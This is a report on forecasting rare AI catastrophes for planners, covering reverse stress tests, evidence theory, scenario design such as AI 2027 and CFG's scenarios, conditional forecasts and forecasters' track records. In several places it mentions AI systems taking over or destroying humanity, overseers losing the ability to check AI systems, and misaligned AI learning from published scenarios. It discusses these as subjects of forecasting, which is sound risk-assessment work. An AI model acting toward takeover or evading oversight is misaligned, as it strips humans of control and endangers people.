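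An earlier version of the study (Dallari and Gattini, 2024, in *Macrofinancial stress-testing*) gives figures for individual years. In the 2025 scenario, the euro area's economy shrinks by 6.3% over three years. The model's 10th percentile was growth of 1.6%, and its estimated probability of an outcome worse than the scenario was 1.7%.

These probabilities can be sensitive to the choice of data. For the same 2021 scenario, the model gave an 8.5% chance of a worse outcome when the economists used data from the last quarter of 2020, and an 83% chance when they used the average of the first three quarters, which included the start of the pandemic. The probability changed this much even though the model drew on more than thirty years of data.

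### Starting from the damage

In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test, which started with a loss instead of a scenario. Supervisors told 110 banks to assume a fall of at least 300 basis points in their main capital ratio, which compares a bank's best-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a ratio of 16%, for example, would fall to 13% or lower. Each bank then had to find a geopolitical event that could cause that loss (ECB Banking Supervision, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026).

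The supervisors based the 300 points on past crises, in which the median loss in banking sectors that lost capital was about 225 to 250 points in a year. They did not let banks assume any new government support, and they asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one.

The banks' scenarios included wars, cyberattacks, sanctions and energy supply disruptions, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. ECB Banking Supervision points out that this could mean a bank is safe or that its models are not sensitive enough to the scenario. Supervisors also noticed that many banks planned similar emergency measures, which might work less well if they all took them at once.

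The planner could adapt this by specifying a loss, such as six months in which nobody outside the laboratory can check what its AI systems are doing, and asking all fifty experts for the most credible route to it. This avoids choosing an outlier at the start. As with the banks, if the experts can make the plan fail only with a far-fetched event, either the plan is strong or they have missed its weak points. The planner should also check whether other departments are counting on the same few specialists in an emergency.

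Most of these measurement methods do not carry over to AI. The historical score needs a worst episode on record, and there has been no AI catastrophe to set at 100. The statistical measures need decades of data in which the main relationships stay fairly stable, but AI capabilities and the tests used to measure them have changed a great deal in a few years. AI safety also has no equivalent of the capital ratio, a single quantity whose loss would mean roughly the same thing for every institution. A planner who calls an AI scenario "a one-in-fifty event" is therefore reporting somebody's judgment, even if the phrase sounds like the result of a bank model.

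### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes replacing a single probability with two numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides are not stars, so the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the unseen sides. Someone who insisted on a single probability might assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones and say 1/3.

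An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). In Lohn's scheme, the ordinary probability is C / (C + N). An expert with the numbers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would therefore both report a 25% chance of catastrophe, even though the second has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. A planner should question the first expert about the evidence but give the second expert's 25% hardly any weight, since there is little evidence behind it to question.

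Combining experts' views makes the difference larger. Suppose two experts who rely on independent evidence say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Meaning of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Share it out in proportion (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
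| Evidence against a catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | No conflict arises | 32% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on its absence with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04. In the last row, evidence for a catastrophe is missing only if both experts are ignorant, so Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32. The same two opening answers can therefore give a combined Belief from 3% to 32%.

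This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, but it also shows how much depends on which rule the analyst chooses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that none suits every case. Experts on AI have often read the same papers, which breaks the assumption of independence, so Lohn suggests combining their views with a method closer to averaging.

Another drawback of Plausibility for scenario work is that a strange idea can score close to 100% because nobody has looked for evidence against it. The planner can use a low score to reject a scenario, but should not treat a high one as a reason to choose it. Lohn's practical advice is to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event happening, as well as how probable it is.

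### Writing catastrophes and pricing them separately

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a different difficulty, which is that somebody has to think of an AI catastrophe before anyone can give it a probability. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose an institution that would steadily move events from the third group into the second.

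An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what and which decisions could have prevented it. It sends the account to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates of events that have really occurred. The agency adds up the estimates, publishes the account with the new total, and repeats the process with another catastrophe.

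For each type of event, the expected yearly loss is the yearly frequency λ times the average damage ξ. Suppose the underwriters expect one type of AI accident to happen once every 500 years and cause $50 billion in damage. That adds $100 million a year to the total expected loss. An analyst who does not speculate might still account for imagined risks some of the time. If this analyst accounts for a fraction π of the risk, the estimate falls short by (1 − π)λξ, which is $70 million a year when π is 30%.

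In this model, speculation beats doing nothing largely because the underwriters' errors in estimating damage are assumed to average out to zero. If they consistently overestimate, more speculation brings more exaggeration. Carpenter and colleagues consider this case and rely on the separation between the scenario writers and the underwriters. People who have spent weeks writing a disaster scenario may come to believe in it, whereas an independent underwriter can read the same account and give it a frequency close to zero.

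Having different people write the scenario and judge its likelihood also helps with sincerity, because the writers do not have to believe their story. A planner could ask the two experts at 99% to write the scenario and a group of conventional experts to estimate its probability. If the outliers are exaggerating for effect, they can influence which scenario the department examines, but not directly the probability it receives.

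Insurers in the United States already do something similar. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, the government gives them an imaginary attack on a named city, with an exact time and wind direction, and they estimate their losses. In the example that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government asks only for the size of those losses, not for the probability of the attack. This is a helpful precedent for half of the proposal, but it doesn't cover estimating the probability of an AI scenario, which is the harder half.

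Underwriters are also prone to the conjunction fallacy, especially when a story specifies a place, a date and a method. To check for this, the planner could give half the underwriters the full story and the other half only a one-sentence description of the outcome. If those who read the story give the higher probability, the detail has probably misled them. The total should then use the probability of the general type of event, with the story as one example.

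Carpenter and colleagues mention several other risks. Writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble what they already know. Malicious people, and perhaps misaligned AI systems, could learn from the published accounts. Analysts who have imagined many possibilities may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

### How AI 2027 was built

The best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027*, relied on the views of a small group. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It describes, in steps of a few months, how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. In one ending, the leading company races ahead and AI destroys humanity, and in the other, the company slows down.

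The authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and started again, several times. They drew on trends in computing power and capabilities, ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

This was careful work, but it did not measure what experts think, because reviewers can correct an error or improve an episode without accepting the dates. The authors already expected much faster progress than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2047. *AI 2027* is therefore a tail view with unusually thorough reasoning behind it. Unlike most scenarios, it also makes dated predictions that can be checked against events.

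The title misled some readers about what the authors believed. They thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years for the main breakthroughs, but their median dates were later. An expert who gave 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, would still expect a story set in 2027 to have the wrong date. Anyone who writes a scenario around the most likely year should also say how likely that year is.

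### The five Centre for Future Generations scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started from a list of variables instead of a story. Between August 2024 and April 2025, according to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, its staff listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. They cut these to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a reliable alignment method exists, and whether major powers sign a binding safety agreement.

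Each of the nine factors is either true or false, so there are 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten types. The published set has five scenarios. Outside experts gave feedback during the process.

CFG gives four examples of combinations it excluded or merged. It thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research. It saw little point in distinguishing solved from unsolved alignment if AI research was not automated. It judged that one developer could not be a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China was under a year, unless there was an international agreement. Finally, it left out futures in which powerful open models are available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. On a natural reading, these four rules alone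 reduce the 512 combinations to 210.

The rule about the leading developer is mostly a matter of logic, but the one about the arms race is a prediction. Somebody with a tail view might reject it, since governments could start racing before automated research exists because they expect it. CFG dropped the possibility of harmless open models "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. That is a sensible choice for a stress test, but it means the finished set can't be used to estimate probabilities. For example, misuse would not be 80% likely just because four of five scenarios contained it.

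True-or-false factors also don't capture extremes. AI that makes research three times as fast counts the same as AI that makes it 300 times as fast. The nine core factors leave out a sudden jump that CFG considered, in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, though the two experts at 99% would probably want it included.

CFG also exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team and took early ideas from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. This exchange probably improved the work, but a planner should not count the two projects as independent sources where they agree.

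### Forecasts that assume the scenario

A conditional forecast can connect a scenario with probabilities. The organisers describe a future and ask experts what would follow if it happened. In 2025 METR ran a small pilot study of this kind, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress, and then the chance of various social consequences if it happened.

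LEAP asked about catastrophe in the same way in 2026. The median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts who most doubt rapid progress can still answer such a question, so the planner learns the whole panel's view of the scenario, not only the view of those who expect it.

Conditional forecasts also reveal tail views that an overall figure hides. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 6%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance and agrees on the 2%, but puts the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress at 82%, so the overall risk is again 6%. The planner needs the first expert to explain how progress could become rapid, and the second to explain why rapid progress would be so dangerous.

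The difference between 2% and 10% may not be due to speed alone. A world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition and weaker regulation, and the experts may have had these in mind when they answered. If so, slowing AI down would remove only part of the extra risk. To find out how much, the organisers would have to ask the experts what would happen if a government slowed progress and everything else stayed the same.

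### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases or accepted theory, so they must rely on personal judgment. A good record of forecasting elections or wars does not show skill at judging an unprecedented event. They add that a government needs reasons people can examine before it restricts what they may do, and that a number based on intuition is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be.

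They are right that the evidence is weak, and the earlier experiments on wording support them. If a new answer format can change the public's median estimate by a factor of 600,000, no government should set a budget by the exact figure. But a government that ignores the figures still has to judge the risk. A department that spends nothing on a safeguard is acting as if the danger were too small to justify the cost, and it may never have discussed whether that is true.

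A planner can make that judgment explicit by working out the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It pays for itself if the catastrophe is more than 5% likely, since 0.1 × 5% × $1 trillion is $5 billion. Taken at face value, LEAP's medians imply that the safeguard would be worth $10 billion if progress is rapid and $2 billion if it is slow, so only rapid progress would justify it. The department could spend a little now on designing the safeguard and agree in advance which signs of rapid progress would lead it to fund the rest.

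But if the medians could easily be wrong by a factor of three, the true risk might be 6% under slow progress or 3.3% under rapid progress, and either would reverse the decision. The planner should then look for a cheaper safeguard. One that removed the same share of the risk for $500 million would be worth buying at any probability above 0.5%, and the true risk would be higher than that in both cases even if the medians were three times too high.

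## Checking extreme views against what happened

A planner can eventually compare experts' probabilities with events, but for small probabilities this takes a lot of data. Suppose two forecasters answer the same series of independent questions about rare events, and one always says 1% while the other always says 3%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster by three. Each event that fails to happen multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. If p is the right probability and q the wrong one, the number of questions it should take before the evidence favours p by 20 to 1 is roughly

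ln 20 / [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

This comes to about 230 questions if 3% is right and 325 if 1% is right, and the number grows quickly as the probabilities shrink.

Extreme views are much easier to test than ordinary ones. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance to each of several early steps towards a catastrophe, and the expert's colleagues give each step 1%. If a step happens, the evidence favours the expert by 60 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the colleagues by 0.99/0.4, or about 2.5 to 1, and if four independent steps all fail to happen, it favours them by more than 35 to 1. A few years of forecasting questions with set deadlines can therefore discredit an outlier or force the colleagues to reconsider. The same questions would show almost nothing about whether an ordinary expert's 1% should have been 3%.

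### Why one famous success proves little

The forecaster's dilemma can badly mislead people who check forecasts only after a disaster. Suppose 5 of 100 possible disasters happen, and a careful forecaster had given each of the 100 a 5% chance while an alarmist had given each 90%. If a newspaper checks only the five that happened, the alarmist's average Brier loss is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.90. Over all 100, the alarmist's loss is 0.77 and the careful forecaster's is 0.05.

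The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only if the organisers decide which forecasts to score before they know the outcomes. If they decide afterwards, they can favour people who always predict disaster by scoring only the disasters, or people who never predict it by scoring only the quiet years.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found a related pattern among forecasters who do not always predict extremes. In a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, a correct forecast of an extreme outcome could be a sign of poor judgment. Good forecasters seldom make extreme forecasts because they discount weak evidence. People who take weak evidence at face value make many extreme forecasts, and occasionally one comes true.

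A hypothetical panel has 80 careful forecasters and 20 rash ones. In a year that turns out to be extreme, each careful forecaster has a 5% chance of having predicted it, and each rash one has a 30% chance. On average, four careful forecasters and six rash ones will have been right, so the rash forecasters make up a fifth of the panel but more than half of those who were right.

The planner should therefore ask experts with a famous success for a list of all their extreme forecasts, because two successes would be impressive out of three forecasts but not out of forty.

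### Checking the tail itself

An expert can be well calibrated on ordinary outcomes and still be badly wrong about extreme ones. Scoring the expert's forecasts does little to reveal this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell a correct forecast from one with the wrong tail, and shows that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem.

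They propose two checks instead. Suppose an analyst forecasts next year's losses from cyberattacks at 200 companies, giving each company a 5% chance of losing more than $100 million. The first check, on occurrence, is whether about ten companies lose that much. The second, on severity, is whether about half of those large losses exceed the median that the forecast implies for losses above $100 million.

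A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. An analyst who triples the probability of every large loss may still correctly describe how bad they are. Another analyst may predict the right number of large losses without knowing which companies are vulnerable. The worst losses will then often hit companies the analyst thought fairly safe, and will look far more severe than the analyst predicted.

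Checking an expert's view of severity can take years. In the earlier example of an expert on cyberattacks, a log-normal distribution and a power law fitted the same answers. Among losses above $100 million, half should exceed $155 million under the log-normal distribution, and about 64% should under the power law. With only ten losses above $100 million, the expected counts would be five and six or seven, which are hard to tell apart. Losses above $1 billion would be more informative, because they make up 1% of losses above $100 million under the log-normal distribution and 10% under the power law. However, the planner might wait years for one.

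Allen and colleagues tried their method on European rainfall, which has long records. There are no records of AI catastrophes, so a planner can check tails only for things that people measure often, such as losses from cyberattacks.

### The first results of the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions that have known answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected in 2022. Three of the benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

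| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability of the actual outcome | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four questions were independent, the planner could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress would now be more than 98% confident in the experts.

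But the questions are not independent, because better language models improve the results on all four. Suppose both groups agree that each result has an 80% chance if AI progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and that the results are otherwise unrelated. The groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, then imply that the experts gave fast progress a 26% chance and the superforecasters about 6%. Getting all four results is very unlikely unless progress is fast, so it is roughly four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Confidence in the experts would rise from 50% to about 80%, and the fourth result would add hardly anything to the first three.

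The olympiad result also involved some luck. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. If the contest had included another very hard problem, the systems might have missed gold, and the experts' lead would have looked smaller.

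On climate technology, the experts did worse. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own subjects, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

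Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score was equivalent to the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

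The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change does well on both, but it would have missed the olympiad gold. A planner preparing for upheaval needs forecasters who can predict when a trend will break, and an average score is a poor way to find them when most of the questions involved little change.

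The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' forecasting accuracy and their views about long-run dangers. The accuracy scores therefore support neither the worried participants nor the sceptics. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

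### A bet with the credit fixed in advance

Two people with strong views on AI risk also made public forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One was Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it 16%.

Christiano also proposed in advance how much each outcome should count. A gold medal would get Yudkowsky one bit of credit, since log₂(16/8) = 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI failed to win gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because log₂(92/84) is about 0.13. One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too strong a reaction to a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that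 people could reasonably update less.

Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too had thought gold unlikely. But Christiano had predicted that the hardest olympiad problems would be especially difficult for machines, and gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest one. The Google and OpenAI systems failed on one very hard problem in 2025. The planner should record both that Christiano's probability did worse than Yudkowsky's and that Christiano's reasoning held up fairly well.

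Christiano's views later became more extreme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A planner who had classified Christiano as the moderate of the pair in 2022 would need to interview him again.

### The record of *AI 2027* and its authors

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027* wrote that description, so it is not independent. There is also a selection problem, because if a hundred people had written such accounts in 2021, readers would now remember the best one, and part of its success would be luck.

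*AI 2027* is a better test because it was published before the events it described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario predicted for a year after publication would arrive after about 18 months.

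Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including one that AI assistants able to operate a computer would appear but struggle to attract users. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened by then.

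Lifland and Kokotajlo had to choose how to combine the measures. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. To their credit, they prefer the lower range and explain why, although the higher figures would have made their scenario look more accurate. A planner should still have someone other than the forecasters grade the predictions, using a method agreed before the results are in.

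The authors' forecasts also changed, moving to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2026 refer to two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
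|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Even odds by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies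 or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. People already known for expecting fast progress had underestimated it. Evidently, someone who holds an extreme view can still be too confident about the rest of the range.

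The new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate. One method keeps only the simulated futures that match that estimate, which gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But such futures were rare in the model's simulations, so its mechanics may be wrong in ways that filtering cannot fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

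Other informed people drew weaker conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and suspects that some people are overreacting, partly because they had not updated earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had endorsed METR's findings but objects to this use of them. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but it does not show that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in every other field, where a shortage of data could hold them back. Planners can track these two steps separately, since an expert who is right about the first in 2027 could still be wrong about the second.

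Another prominent tail view, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open models would fade. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grades later.

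### How the sceptics did

Sceptics deserve the same scrutiny as people who expect rapid change. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, many of them in the form "no earlier than". He reviewed them in 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, which some people had thought unreasonably pessimistic. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading service, had reached five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

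Some of the predictions were too optimistic. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to take off more than once a week by 2026, but by then both companies offering them had paused their flights, one to develop a new vehicle and the other to concentrate on the Moon.

"No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than exact dates, because they stay correct however late the event happens. They resemble the no-change algorithm that did well in the XPT. Brooks also changed some of the criteria. For the 50 cities, he counts taxis that receive remote help from humans, which makes the prediction more likely to fail. In other cases, he wants credit when a technology arrives in a different form from the one its promoters promised.

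Brooks's good record of forecasts about robots and cars is only limited evidence that his forecasts about language models will be right. His doubts concern machines that must cope with cluttered homes and busy streets, where progress has been slow. A planner could reasonably trust him more about when a robot will help an elderly person out of bed than about when AI will automate a laboratory's research.

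Sceptical forecasts about AI and mathematics fared worse. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the olympiad result that AI achieved three years later. That miss alone is weak evidence against them, since about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. But they also gave low probabilities to the other three AI results, so a planner who had treated their forecasts as the safe choice would have underestimated AI on all four.

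### Forecasts for a single year

The AI Digest asked 421 people in a survey to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. The respondents leaned towards fast progress and high risk.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
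| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents were fairly accurate about benchmarks and did not generally overestimate them. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and greatly overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

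Epoch AI reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean, and a year of results can't settle that disagreement. One may think that an AI system that passes the tests can nearly run a laboratory, while another thinks that real research is too messy for the tests to capture.

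LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. Participants forecast METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

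The experts had a reasonable basis for their median forecast, which almost exactly matched the historical trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every 216 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the historical doubling time for METR's tasks, at a 50% success rate, as about 210 days. But Greenblatt also found that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach 5.6 hours by the end of 2026, or about 10 hours starting from the May result. The planner should check which trend a consensus forecast continues, because a forecaster with an outlying view may only be extrapolating from more recent data.

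Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The May result made 2037 look very late and 2030 probably too late.

### Longer records from other fields

AI forecasts have short track records, so a planner might look to fields where older forecasts can be checked. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated the probability that national borders would change. Both kinds of event are uncommon but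 not extremely rare, which makes them better practice for tail forecasts than elections are.

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but had no such advantage on border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. This suggests that planners can learn something about long-range skill from short-range results on the same subject. The difference between subjects also fits the XPT, where expertise helped in only one of two fields, AI and climate technology.

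Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Their good record therefore depends partly on one catastrophe not having happened, which is a problem for anyone using such records to choose advisers on catastrophes.

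Tetlock and colleagues list the study's serious weaknesses: small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to think. The study is encouraging evidence that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but it does not prove that AI experts can do it.

Cooke's performance weights have a longer record of testing. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke tested them on 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They repeatedly split each study's seed questions into two parts, calculated the experts' weights from one part, and tested those weights on the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen less than one time in a thousand.

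That is a good reason to test experts before averaging their answers. The held-back questions came from the same studies as the questions used to set the weights, so a planner could run a harder test by setting weights with questions about the next six months and checking those weights against events two or three years later.

### What a planner can check early

An interviewer can check some forecasts for consistency before the outcome is known. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people often underestimate how quickly risks add up. If the risk in each five-year period is a constant 10%, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance over five years and 12% over 25 must believe that nearly all the risk falls in the first five years. The interviewer can ask why, and if the expert has no answer, at least one of the two numbers is not a considered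 belief.

The planner can also check how much a forecast moves. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p and updates correctly on new evidence. The squared changes in the forecast, added up until the outcome is known, should then average p(1 − p). The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test from this idea. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the expected total is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 10%, then to 50%, 20% and 60%, has already reached 0.45. That can happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who does it on many questions is overreacting to the news. A forecast that never moves over many eventful years is also suspicious.

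The test works only if the question stays the same, so a planner couldn't apply it directly to Kokotajlo's changing milestones. He moved his dates later during a year when AI progress fell behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and earlier when it sped up, as a sincere forecaster should.

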